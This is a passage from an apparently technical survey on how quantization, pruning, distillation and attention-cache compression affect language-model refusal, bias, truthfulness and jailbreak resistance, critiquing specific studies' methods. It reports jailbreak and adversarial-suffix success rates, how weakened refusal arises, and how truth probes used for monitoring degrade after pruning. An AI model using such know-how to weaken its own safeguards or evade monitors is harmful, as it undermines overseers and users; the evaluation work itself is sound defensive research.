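Many operators check a compressed model's general quality first and test its safety only if something looks wrong. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this shortcut on 51 builds of six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights. Forty of the builds, including the originals, were in GGUF formats, five were in AWQ and six were in GPTQ. The GGUF names run from Q8_0 to Q2_K, and the number gives the approximate bits per weight.

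Nine builds kept their quality while refusing at least 10 points less often. Kadadekar counted quality as kept if BERTScore, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to a reference answer, fell by no more than 2 points. A tenth build just missed that limit. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), from the research project behind these results, also gives refusal rates according to a judge model, usually Google's Gemma 3 12B. The table shows changes in points:

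| Model | Format | BERTScore | Refusal, by keyword | Refusal, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | not listed |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
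| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | not listed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.7 |
| Mistral-7B (borderline) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

The measured losses for GGUF depend on the scoring method. By the judge's labels, the three GGUF builds in the table lost only 4 to 8 points, below Kadadekar's 10-point threshold. The two methods differed even more on the Q2_K build of Llama-3.2-1B, which lost 57 points by keyword search and 2 by the judge's labels. At such low precision a model may refuse in unusual words or write gibberish, and the keyword search, which looks for about 15 stock phrases, counts both as compliance. Mistral-7B's refusals were hard for the search to find even at 8 bits, where it found 24% and the judge found 91%. Its keyword losses are therefore a poor measure of how often it refused.

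The judge may have rated some replies as safer than they were. Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies, and the two judges' labels matched on 89.9% of them. However, the second judge labeled 371 replies as compliance that the first had labeled as partial refusals, because the replies wrapped harmful content in a disclaimer. Nobody checked either judge's labels against human labels.

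From Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M, no model's judged refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points, and the largest change at Q4_K_M was an increase. Refusal rates measured by keyword fell by 12 to 68 points in all eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. These builds used about 4 bits per weight, more than the 3.5 of Q3_K_S, so lower precision alone can't explain the difference.

### A possible flaw in the comparison of formats

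The software may explain part of it. Banterhearts ran the originals and the GGUF builds in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, but ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Ollama normally applies a model's chat template automatically, while a tester using Transformers has to apply it in code. Without the template's markers, a model may continue the text instead of answering as an assistant, which would make it refuse less often.

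The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B scored 26 and 27 points higher than the original on ROUGE-L, a quality score that measures word overlap with a reference answer. Rounding a model's weights should not improve it that much. Banterhearts attributes the gain to the models writing fluent answers to harmful requests instead of short refusals, but this explanation doesn't fit because the quality prompts were ordinary tasks, such as summarizing and coding. A difference in how the two programs formatted prompts or handled replies could explain both the higher quality scores and the lower refusal rates.

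Kaya ran AWQ builds in the same software as the originals, and the AWQ build of Qwen2.5-3B showed only the same modest rise in compliance as the default 4-bit build. Running the 16-bit originals in Transformers would show how much of the loss Kadadekar measured came from AWQ and GPTQ themselves. Without that control, the ranking of formats is uncertain.

Kadadekar's broader conclusion is that good quality scores are no reason to skip safety tests, and it doesn't depend on the ranking. Among GGUF builds alone, refusal tended to fall along with quality in Mistral-7B (correlation +0.57) but to rise as quality fell in Qwen2.5-7B (−0.61). Each correlation rests on only five builds, but an operator could not have used one model's pattern to predict the other's.

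### Bias, truthfulness and jailbreaks on the same builds

Because the same builds also answered questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, the results allow one of the few direct comparisons between behaviors. This table shows changes in points from the 16-bit original:

| Build | Refusal, by judge | BBQ answers that avoid the stereotype | Truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q2_K | −2.3 | −16.2 | −11.0 |
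| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | −37.4 | −6.1 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | −44.3 | −20.7 | −5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Q2_K | 0.0 | −17.7 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −22.7 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | −21.8 | −17.7 | +10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Q2_K | −8.9 | +5.0 | +10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AWQ | −16.4 | +2.5 | +9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPTQ | −29.5 | −5.6 | −7.0 |
| Phi-2, Q2_K | +9.1 | +14.2 | +5.0 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | −28.1 | −21.2 | −1.0 |

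In all seven AWQ and GPTQ builds, refusal fell further than the bias measure. In the Q2_K builds of the two Llama models, the bias measure fell by 16 to 18 points while judged refusal barely changed. Which behavior degraded first therefore depended on the format, or on the software used with it. At Q4_K_M, neither measure changed much, and the bias measure stayed within 3.5 points of its original value in every model.

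The truthfulness column provides almost no evidence either way. Each build was tested on 50 questions, and Banterhearts calculates that a sample this small can reliably detect only changes of about 28 points or more. The automatic scorer and the judge also agreed on only 41% of the answers.

The bias measure may count an unreadable answer as avoiding the stereotype, which is probably why Phi-2 scored 99% on it at Q2_K.

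Neither work lists jailbreak results for each build. The refusal rates pool 120 jailbreak prompts with about 100 plain requests from AdvBench. A separate table on the wording of refusals shows a 90-point drop for Phi-2's GPTQ build, although its pooled refusal rate started at only 58.6%. That table must therefore cover only part of the set, most likely AdvBench, and subtracting its results from the pooled figures gives a rough estimate for the jailbreaks. Counting refusals by keyword, the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B lost about 59 points on plain requests and 76 on jailbreaks, while Phi-2's lost 90 and 27. If this reading is right, jailbreak resistance didn't consistently fail before plain refusal.

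### When models stop answering "unknown"

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, examined bias at five precision levels. They gave three models 12,148 BBQ questions in which the text doesn't reveal the answer, so that "unknown" is always correct. Each build answered every question five times with a little randomness, for a total of 911,100 answers. The researchers then took the questions on which the 16-bit original had never chosen the stereotyped answer, and counted how many drew it at least once from each compressed build:

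| Precision | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 6-bit | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 4-bit | 2.2% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| 3-bit | 6.0% | 17.7% | 21.1% |

The 4-bit and 3-bit figures are well above those for the 8-bit builds, which serve as a null comparison. The changes were also stable across runs. The averages imply that the 3-bit builds gave the stereotyped answer to an affected question in about nine runs out of ten.

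This count includes only changes for the worse, however. Some questions moved the other way. Those on which the originals had always given the stereotyped answer drew it only 71% of the time at 3 bits. The overall shares are therefore more informative:

| Answer | 16-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 76.4% | 63.1% |
| The stereotyped group | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The other group (the remainder) | 6.1% | 12.7% |

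The answers that were no longer "unknown" split almost evenly between the two groups. The BBQ bias score introduced earlier, which *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) also uses, simplifies to

(stereotyped answers − answers naming the other group) / all answers

The models named the stereotyped group more often at 3 bits than at 16 bits, which can hurt the people concerned, but their net preference for that group hardly changed, from 11.4% at 16 bits to 11.5% at 3 bits.

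Rath and Maliakkal conclude that compression returns a model to stereotypes it learned before safety training. The shares better fit the simpler explanation that the models became less able or less inclined to answer that they didn't know. The result is therefore at least as relevant to testing honesty as to testing bias.

Because every question was unanswerable, the study could not show whether the models still recognized a lack of evidence. A model that had stopped choosing "unknown" altogether would get the same result as one that could no longer tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) avoids this problem by also including BBQ questions that the text does answer and counting "unknown" as a mistake on those. Comparing how often a model chooses "unknown" on each type of question helps show whether it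 can tell them apart, just as comparing refusal with over-refusal helps show whether it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was an inconsistent warning sign of stereotyping. It rose by less than 0.2% at 8 bits and by 2.8% to 10.5% at 4 bits. (The study's abstract puts the 4-bit rise under 3%, but its table contradicts this.) At 3 bits, perplexity rose 27.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.2% for Mistral-7B, yet Qwen's rate of questions that newly drew stereotyped answers was only about a third of Mistral's.

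Evidence on other kinds of honesty is thinner. Rath and Maliakkal cite experiments in fields such as biomedicine and finance, which found that Llama-2-Chat's rate of invented facts changed little at 8 bits and increased noticeably at 4 bits. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) examines a related property, whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, using six quantization methods at 2 to 8 bits. For a given total number of bits, reliability peaked in 4-bit models. An operator with a fixed amount of memory may therefore do better with a 4-bit model than with a smaller one at 8 bits. This comparison doesn't show that rounding a particular model to 4 bits makes it more honest.

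### Precision and sampling temperature together

The tests so far used little or no randomness, but many services sample their replies. Temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero the model always writes its most likely token, and higher settings give less likely tokens a better chance. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes how raising the temperature weakens refusal by making the model more likely to start its reply with something other than a refusal, even on prompts it would refuse at temperature zero.

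A test at temperature zero can miss a drop in refusals caused by quantization. Suppose that a model begins a refusal to a harmful request 95% of the time at temperature 1 and complies otherwise, but always refuses at temperature zero. A user who asks ten times at temperature 1 has a 40% chance of getting at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If quantization lowers the 95% to 90%, that chance rises to 65%, even though the model still always refuses at temperature zero.

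Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested whether the effects of quantization and temperature compound. They ran nine models at three precisions and six temperatures from 0 to 1, with about 2,000 replies for each combination, and had six models judge the results. The 4-bit versions used AWQ. In seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often at 4 bits than at 16. SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model at the start, showed the clearest loss, with attack success rising from 18.5% to 36.0%.

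Temperature affected the consistency of models' decisions more than the average attack success rate. At temperature 1, Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53% in vulnerable models, even when the average changed little. Their compounding index ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly below zero, so the combined harm was usually no greater than the sum of the separate effects.

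This is reassuring about ordinary 4-bit builds, but it conflicts with the AWQ losses in Kadadekar's matrix. An average over one reply per prompt can also hide the risk from repeated attempts. If a service samples its replies, testers should use the service's real temperature, generate several replies per prompt, and count the prompts that produce at least one harmful reply.

### Why audits disagree

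*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared four quantization methods on Llama and Mistral models, using four benchmarks and some human evaluation. Kaya counts 66 quantized variants in the study. The best method varied at 4 bits, but vector quantization gave the best results at 2 bits.

Vector quantization rounds several weights together. At 2 bits per weight, a group of eight weights has 16 bits, enough for 65,536 patterns. Rounding each weight separately allows the same number of patterns, but they form a regular grid because each weight must take one of four values. Vector quantization can place its patterns where groups of weights occur, which makes the rounding errors smaller. This advantage matters less at 4 bits because the grid is already fine enough.

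Differences between models account for some of the disagreement, as SmolLM3-3B shows, but the exact format matters even within one model. In Kaya's forced-start test, Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose 6.2 points when each group of 64 weights shared a step size, 4.1 points when each group of 32 did, and 8.0 points in a build that mixed 4-bit and 6-bit weights.

Calibration data is another likely cause. If the sample text that guides AWQ or GPTQ contains no harmful requests, neither method is directly optimized to preserve the activations that lead to a refusal. *Q-resafe* (2025) compares quantization methods with and without calibration data. It reports that all of them reduced safety, and that methods that only round a finished model reduced it more than those that continue training the model at low precision.

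The choice of scoring method can reverse a conclusion, as it did for the Q2_K builds. In Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137*, from the same project as the Banterhearts reports, keyword scores and judges agreed on AdvBench scarcely more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.013, where 1 is perfect agreement). The two methods hardly ever picked out the same failures, though they may still have agreed on most replies, because kappa is often low when nearly all replies fall into one category.

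Some reports also draw on very little evidence. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a request that a model refused at 16 bits but fulfilled in NF4, a 4-bit format, and says this happened because rounding suppressed the model's safety training. A single changed response could be ordinary noise, so it can't show that the 4-bit model refuses less overall.

### Order of failure and model size

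Results for larger models also cast doubt on a fixed order. *QuantiBias* (2026) includes Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model that its developers trained from Qwen3.6-27B. When it continued openings that invited a stereotype, it endorsed the stereotype in 28.1% of its answers, compared with 7.7% for the full-precision model. A second judge found a rise of 17.4 points. The model's accuracy on BBQ fell by 7.7 points, but its refusal rate for harmful requests held steady. The two Llama models at Q2_K showed the same pattern by the judge's labels, while Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds showed the opposite.

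Bonsai-27B is an imperfect guide to ordinary quantization because it was trained at low precision, which can repair some damage and cause other changes. Still, it shows the risk of testing only refusal, since an operator who did so would have missed the main change.

The studies show safety losses accelerating below a certain precision more consistently than they show any order in which behaviors degrade. In Rath and Maliakkal's study, losses rose most steeply between 4 and 3 bits. In the GGUF builds, the largest changes in both refusal and bias mostly came at Q2_K. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 138-143*, which covers models of up to 14.8 billion weights, describes quantization below Q3_K_S as catastrophic for safety under several kinds of attack. Testers who plan to release a 4-bit build can therefore benefit from testing a 3-bit one too. If the 3-bit build fails badly, even small changes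 to the 4-bit recipe deserve a full retest.

Most of the other models in these studies have 8 billion weights or fewer, and larger ones may tolerate rounding better. Kaya cites Park and colleagues, who forced GGUF builds to begin their answers with compliant words and found that the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. This is a reason to expect smaller shifts in a model with 70 billion weights or more, but such models are still worth testing because there is little direct evidence on refusal at that size.

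### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to use more bits per weight. Banterhearts lists Q5_K_M at about 5.5 bits per weight and Q4_K_M at about 4.85, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 0.65 GB more at Q5_K_M. Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as the lowest level that did not have to be rejected for any of the six models, though each model still needs its own review.

If memory is too tight for that, an operator can change what the rounding is optimized to preserve. GPTQ treats an error that turns a refusal into compliance the same as a harmless error of equal size. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) adds a safety term to the objective. A contrastive loss can, for example, reward a model for staying close to the safety-trained model and far from the same model before safety training. *Q-realign* (2026) restores safety during quantization, which avoids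 a separate round of training afterward.

Other methods act on particular weights. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) protects the weights that matter most to fairness and safety, and its tests include harmful requests in Korean and Arabic as well as English. Rath and Maliakkal suggest keeping the weights behind abstention at full precision, although they haven't tested this. If 1% of the weights stayed at 16 bits and the rest took 4.5, the average would rise only to about 4.6 bits, plus a little memory to record which weights those are. Finding the right weights is the hard part. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this didn't distinguish the dangerous builds from the rest.

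An operator can also repair a model after quantizing it. *Q-resafe* adjusts the quantized weights so that the model's safety again matches the original's, while trying to preserve its usefulness. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le proposes projecting the quantized weights back into a "safety-aligned subspace." Projection keeps only the part of a change that lies along chosen directions, so it depends on choosing those directions well.

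Repairs that train or calibrate on safety data take extra computing time and a set of suitable prompts that must differ from the test prompts. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests more often may also start refusing harmless ones. Each repair also produces a new build with its own rounding errors, so the operator has to rerun all the tests, including those for behaviors the repair did not target.

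## Testing pruned and otherwise shrunken models

The damage from pruning depends on which weights the method deletes. Testers can reuse the paired tests used for quantized models, but they should also record the pruning pattern, the pruning method and the sample text it used to choose the weights.

### How developers shrink a model

Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights wherever they seem least useful. Semi-structured pruning zeroes a fixed number of weights in every block, such as two in every four (2:4) or four in every eight (4:8). Both patterns remove half the weights, but 4:8 allows more choice about which ones. If the four most useful weights in a block of eight are the first four, 4:8 can keep them all, while 2:4 has to delete two. Structured pruning removes whole rows, attention heads or layers.

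How much pruning speeds up a model depends largely on the pruning pattern. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B processed about 41,500 tokens per second before pruning, 42,300 after unstructured pruning and 71,200 after 2:4 pruning. Operators who prune for speed are therefore likely to use 2:4, and test results for unstructured pruning may be too optimistic for them.

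Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights. Wanda, a popular alternative, also runs some sample text (the calibration data) through the model and gives each weight the score

S = |W| × ‖X‖

where ‖X‖ is the overall size of that weight's input across the sample. Take the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04 again, with inputs of size 1, 1, 4 and 1. The scores are 0.70, 0.31, 0.48 and 0.04, so Wanda keeps 0.70 and 0.12, while magnitude pruning keeps 0.70 and −0.31. SparseGPT, another common method, also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones.

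Two other techniques produce smaller models without leaving zeros. Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce a larger teacher's output probabilities. Low-rank factorization replaces a weight matrix of n × m numbers with two thinner matrices that hold r(n + m) numbers in total. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 1,024, that cuts 16.8 million numbers to 8.4 million. A smaller r loses more of the matrix's detail.

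### Six scores for each method

The first broad comparison was *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), which covered three models, five compression methods and eight aspects of trustworthiness. It found that 4-bit models kept the trustworthiness of their originals, while pruning half the weights or rounding them to 3 bits reduced it significantly. By contrast, the earlier *Pruning for Protection* (2024) reported that removing 10% to 30% of the weights with Wanda made models more resistant to jailbreaks, although heavier pruning made them less safe and Mistral gained very little.

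UniComp, a framework by von Rad and colleagues, extends the comparison to distillation. It combines 30 datasets into six scores. The table shows the percentage of the original model's score that each build kept, first for Llama-3.1-8B and then for Qwen-2.5-7B. All the pruned builds had half their weights removed.

| Method | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness | Robustness | Privacy | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
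| Wanda, unstructured | 89 / 94 | 101 / 77 | 85 / 58 | 84 / 97 | 95 / 108 | 89 / 98 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 56 / 87 | 96 / 89 | 94 / 75 | 73 / 97 | 87 / 106 | 72 / 92 |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | 92 / 97 | 101 / 78 | 71 / 67 | 93 / 96 | 82 / 105 | 96 / 100 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 84 / 91 | 99 / 92 | 90 / 58 | 82 / 97 | 95 / 98 | 82 / 95 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 91 / 93 | 98 / 93 | 68 / 103 | 99 / 102 | 96 / 102 | 100 / 100 |
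| GPTQ, 4-bit | 93 / 94 | 84 / 87 | 77 / 72 | 97 / 103 | 92 / 94 | 99 / 100 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 91 / 95 | 102 / 96 | 70 / 67 | 98 / 104 | 88 / 103 | 96 / 100 |
| Minitron-Depth, distilled | 71 / – | 86 / – | 69 / – | 84 / – | 62 / – | 82 / – |
| Minitron-Width, distilled | 54 / – | 84 / – | 75 / – | 79 / – | 70 / – | 86 / – |
| Low-Rank Clone, distilled | – / 96 | – / 72 | – / 124 | – / 102 | – / 95 | – / 95 |

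The fairness score fell the most in 10 of the 17 builds, truthfulness in three, robustness in two, and privacy and safety in one each. UniComp tested each method at only one strength, so these results show which score fell the most but not which starts to fall at the mildest setting.

The fairness losses may not be real. In the AWQ build of Llama, the stereotype score stayed at 79 and the preference score fell from 49 to 46. Nearly all of the loss came from a third component, which fell from 70 to 6. In this test, the model predicts people's incomes, and the score depends on their sex and race. The detailed results mark lower values as better, but the fairness score counts higher values as better. One of the two must be wrong, so the fairness column can't show whether compression made these models more or less fair.

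The privacy score has a similar flaw. For requests for private information from company emails, it averages the model's refusal rate with its disclosure rates, so a model that discloses more can score higher.

Truthfulness fell furthest in Llama's 2:4 Wanda build, mainly because accuracy on questions the model had to answer from memory dropped from 52% to 13%. However, a quarter of the truthfulness score depends on how much of its original sycophancy score the model kept. The sycophancy score started at only 3.7 and fell to 1.7, so a small change looks like a large loss.

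### Lost refusals behind a steady safety score

UniComp's safety score averages three results: refusal of harmful requests (labeled misuse), resistance to jailbreaks, and performance on XSTest, the test for over-refusal. The jailbreak results are unreliable. Of the 19 jailbreak figures, 13 match a figure in the misuse column to two decimal places, often for a different build or a different model. Someone probably copied numbers into the wrong cells. The automatic judge's labels also matched human labels on only 8 of 13 jailbreak replies, compared with all 13 misuse replies.

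The misuse results are more credible, and they show a clearer pattern:

| Build | Llama-3.1-8B refuses | Qwen-2.5-7B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Three quantized builds | 87.1–88.7% | 87.9–89.6% |
| Wanda, unstructured | 77.9% | 85.9% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 59.5% | 83.8% |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | 80.1% | 81.9% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 68.3% | 79.4% |
| Distilled | 36.0% and 35.6% | 81.2% |

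On this measure, quantization still ranks above pruning, as it did in Hong and colleagues' work. UniComp also reports that the 2:4 pattern reduces refusals more than unstructured pruning does, and that the size of the loss depends heavily on the model. With 2:4 Wanda, Llama lost 27 points and Qwen lost 7.

Llama's combined safety score stayed at 96% of the original, which almost completely hid the model's loss. The model's XSTest score rose from 57 to 65, as one might expect of a model that refuses less of everything, and the doubtful jailbreak figure also rose. A tester who receives a single "safety" score for a pruned model should ask for the component scores.

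Von Rad and colleagues also found that general performance did not predict safety, fairness or privacy scores. Those three scores have the problems described above, so the lack of correlation is weak evidence. Minitron-Width is a stronger example, because it kept 95% of Llama's factual knowledge while its refusal rate fell from 87% to 36%. A distilled model can learn to refuse only if its training includes refusals, so it needs a full set of refusal tests however capable it is.

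### Factual knowledge and instruction-following

Compressed models usually kept their factual knowledge better than their ability to follow instructions. This was true of seven of UniComp's eight pruned builds. Llama's 2:4 Wanda build kept 61% of its score on knowledge questions but only 44% on IFBench, a test of precise instructions. The distilled Minitron models kept 92% and 95% of their knowledge but less than half of their instruction-following. Multi-step reasoning usually declined the most.

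The IFBench figures are imprecise because the benchmark has 300 prompts and the original Llama succeeded on only 28% of them. Their direction still suggests that, in tests of the instruction hierarchy, controls without a conflict matter even more when the model is pruned.

Removing whole layers can produce a different order of degradation. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. All four kept at most 7% of their original scores on calling software functions and solving math problems. Llama-3.2-1B dropped that far after losing only two of its 16 layers.

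Refusal seemed to survive better, partly because of how it was scored. Dhoka and colleagues averaged the share of unsafe prompts a model refused and the share of safe ones it answered, so a model that refused everything or nothing would score 50%. Llama kept 75% of its original score of 83%, but only 39% of its margin above that 50% floor. After Dhoka and colleagues corrected for such floors, the average order from most to least damaged was function calling, math, structured output, knowledge, refusal and instruction-following. Agreement between models was only moderate, and two of the original models scored barely above chance on knowledge.

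Developers usually retrain a model briefly after removing layers, and the choice of training data affects which abilities return, so the retrained version is the one to test.

### What pruning does to the refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the refusal direction in compressed copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They computed a candidate direction for every layer and several token positions, and kept the one that controlled refusal best. A single direction still controlled refusal in all nine compressed models. In four of the five pruned models, the best candidate came from a different layer or token position than in the original model. In all four quantized models, it came from the same layer and token position, and its cosine similarity to the original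 direction was at least 0.99.

The pruned models' directions were less similar, and attacks on most of these models succeeded more often. The table covers 100 harmful AdvBench requests, sent either plainly or with an adversarial suffix, which is text designed to break refusals. For calibration, the Wanda builds used either harmful requests with refusals or general instructions with safety topics filtered out.

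| Model | Pruning | Similarity to original direction | Plain requests that succeed | With adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | None | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| Llama-2 | Wanda, refusals | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-2 | Wanda, general | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama-2 | Magnitude | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3 | None | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3 | Wanda, refusals | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3 | Wanda, general | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

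Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the altered direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones. Their results don't support this well. In both models, calibrating on refusals moved the direction further than calibrating on general instructions did, yet suffix attacks succeeded less often. Directions from different token positions may also differ within a single model, which would lower the similarity even if little else had changed. They also published no attack results for the quantized models. As in Kaya's experiments with quantization, measuring the direction is a poor substitute for testing behavior.

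The 60% figure for magnitude pruning also needs careful interpretation because the plain requests left out Llama-2's chat template. When Chhabra and Khalili sampled five replies per request, attacks on this model succeeded 50% of the time without the template and 1% with it. The scoring also relied on refusal phrases, so some replies counted as successes may be gibberish.

Still, there is good reason to expect pruning to weaken refusal. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which removing as little as 3% of a model's weights compromised its safety. The paper's method detects adversarial prompts and keeps the parts of the network that support refusal. With 30% pruning, it produced refusal rates up to 50% higher than an ordinary version of the same technique.

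Other repairs are applied before or after pruning. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) train a model while gradually removing the neurons that refusal depends on, which forces it to relearn refusal elsewhere. This cut the success of some attacks by up to 90%. Chhabra and Khalili strengthen the original refusal direction in one layer of the pruned model. In magnitude-pruned Llama-2, this lowered the success rate of plain requests only from 60% to about 48%.

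### Damaged models that look fairer

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, compared small language models that developers trained from scratch with larger models that they compressed. The comparison did not include refusal. Its results for Llama-3.1-8B under Wanda show how misleading a fairness score can be on its own:

| Pattern | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness |
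|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.3 | 49.2 | 71.6 | 36.0 |
| Unstructured | 77.2 | 51.6 | 61.0 | 31.8 |
| 4:8 | 75.0 | 48.7 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| 2:4 | 59.6 | 42.2 | 47.3 | 72.0 |

The fairness score doubled in the most damaged build, and UniComp suggests a reason. One of its tests pressures the model to say which of two social groups it prefers. The original Llama scored zero on this test, and the 2:4 Wanda build scored 44. Von Rad and colleagues attribute the rise to the model's weaker ability to follow instructions. Testers should treat any improvement in fairness after heavy pruning as a possible sign of damage until they have read some of the replies.

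Lin and colleagues recommend compressing a larger model rather than training a small one. A 4-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 64 across the four scores, while four models with about half a billion weights or fewer averaged 45 to 52. But SmolLM2-360M scored 49 on privacy, ahead of the compressed model's 40. Larger originals were not always better. Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 55, mostly because it scored 28 on fairness.

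Distillation gave better results here than in UniComp. Qwen2.5-3B gained 1 to 2.5 points on every score after training on the outputs of the 7B version. But it was already a complete model before distillation, whereas the Minitron students started as pruned copies of their teacher.

### Privacy and ethics after low-rank factorization

Low-rank factorization can improve one kind of privacy while weakening another. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) compressed Llama-2-13B to half its size with three such methods. All the compressed models were less likely to reproduce email addresses they might have memorized in training. But when a prompt contained personal details and a request for them, the compressed models leaked more than the original did, even if the prompt also included examples of refusing. When the examples showed leaking instead, they leaked slightly less than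 the original, probably because they followed the examples less closely.

Ethical judgment declined most. Accuracy at deciding whether an action was wrong fell by up to 40% when the prompt contained no examples, and adding examples restored only part of the loss. Fairness stayed close to its original level under BASEL but worsened under the other two methods.

Asante and colleagues report better robustness to altered inputs, but they measured it as the drop in accuracy from clean to altered text. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on clean text and from 60% to 50% on altered text, that drop shrinks from 30 points to 20 even though the model is worse at both. Their main results also come from a base model without chat training, so they can't show how much trained refusal survives.

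### Telling true from false inside a pruned model

Some monitoring systems use probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations to judge whether a statement is true. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on pruned copies, using true and false statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and animals. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. After Wanda removed half the weights, average accuracy fell from 90% to 78% for a simple probe and from 93% to 86% for the most reliable kind.

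The proposed remedy is to prune some layers less than others. Protecting the layers that best separated true from false made the probes slightly worse, because too many important weights were then removed from other layers. Combining that rule with one that protects layers with unusually important weights raised the best probe's accuracy to 88%. Adding expanded TruthfulQA answers to the calibration data helped only sometimes. It slightly improved performance on TruthfulQA, but that benchmark is not a fair test of a model calibrated on its answers.

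A model can score well on probes and still tell users falsehoods, because probe accuracy measures how easily a monitor can separate true from false statements. After pruning, an operator who relies on probes has to retrain and recheck them, and also test whether the model's replies are honest.

### What to check first

The first check is whether the pruned model, run with its proper chat template, still answers coherently and in the requested format. Function calls and JSON output are good early tests because they can collapse after light pruning. If they fail, many other scores will change for reasons unrelated to safety. The next test uses plain harmful requests paired with harmless ones, with broken replies counted separately. Refusal of these harmful requests fell in all eight of UniComp's pruned builds, and a combined score can hide that drop.

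The tester should also find out what calibration text the developer used. In the Wanda example, the weight of 0.12 survived because its input was large on the sample text. If that input were large only for harmful requests, it would be small on a sample of ordinary web text, and Wanda would delete the weight even if refusal depended on it. Chhabra and Khalili's results fit this explanation. With the same method and share of weights removed, suffix attacks on Llama-2 succeeded 24% of the time after general calibration and 13% after calibration on refusals. However, the refusals came from the same benchmark as the test prompts, so the benefit may be smaller on other requests.

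The choice of calibration data can change capabilities just as much. Von Rad and colleagues switched SparseGPT's calibration data from web text to math and science problems, and the pruned Llama's accuracy on school math rose from 37% to 55%. But the same switch cut a 4-bit Qwen's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 80% to 55%. A developer who adds harmful requests and refusals to the calibration data should therefore keep plenty of ordinary text in it.

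## Testing a compressed attention cache

An operator can compress the KV cache through a server setting without changing the model file, so a model that passed every test of its weights can still behave differently once deployed. Eviction removes some tokens from the cache, while quantization keeps them all but makes the model read them less accurately.

Eviction and rounding put different behaviors at risk. Eviction can delete an operator's rule, such as one against revealing the system prompt, because the rule exists only in the conversation. It does not change the weights, which store trained habits such as refusing to explain how to build a bomb. Rounding deletes no rules, but it disturbs the attention calculation in every layer, and trained habits depend on that calculation too.

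### Five ways to choose what to evict

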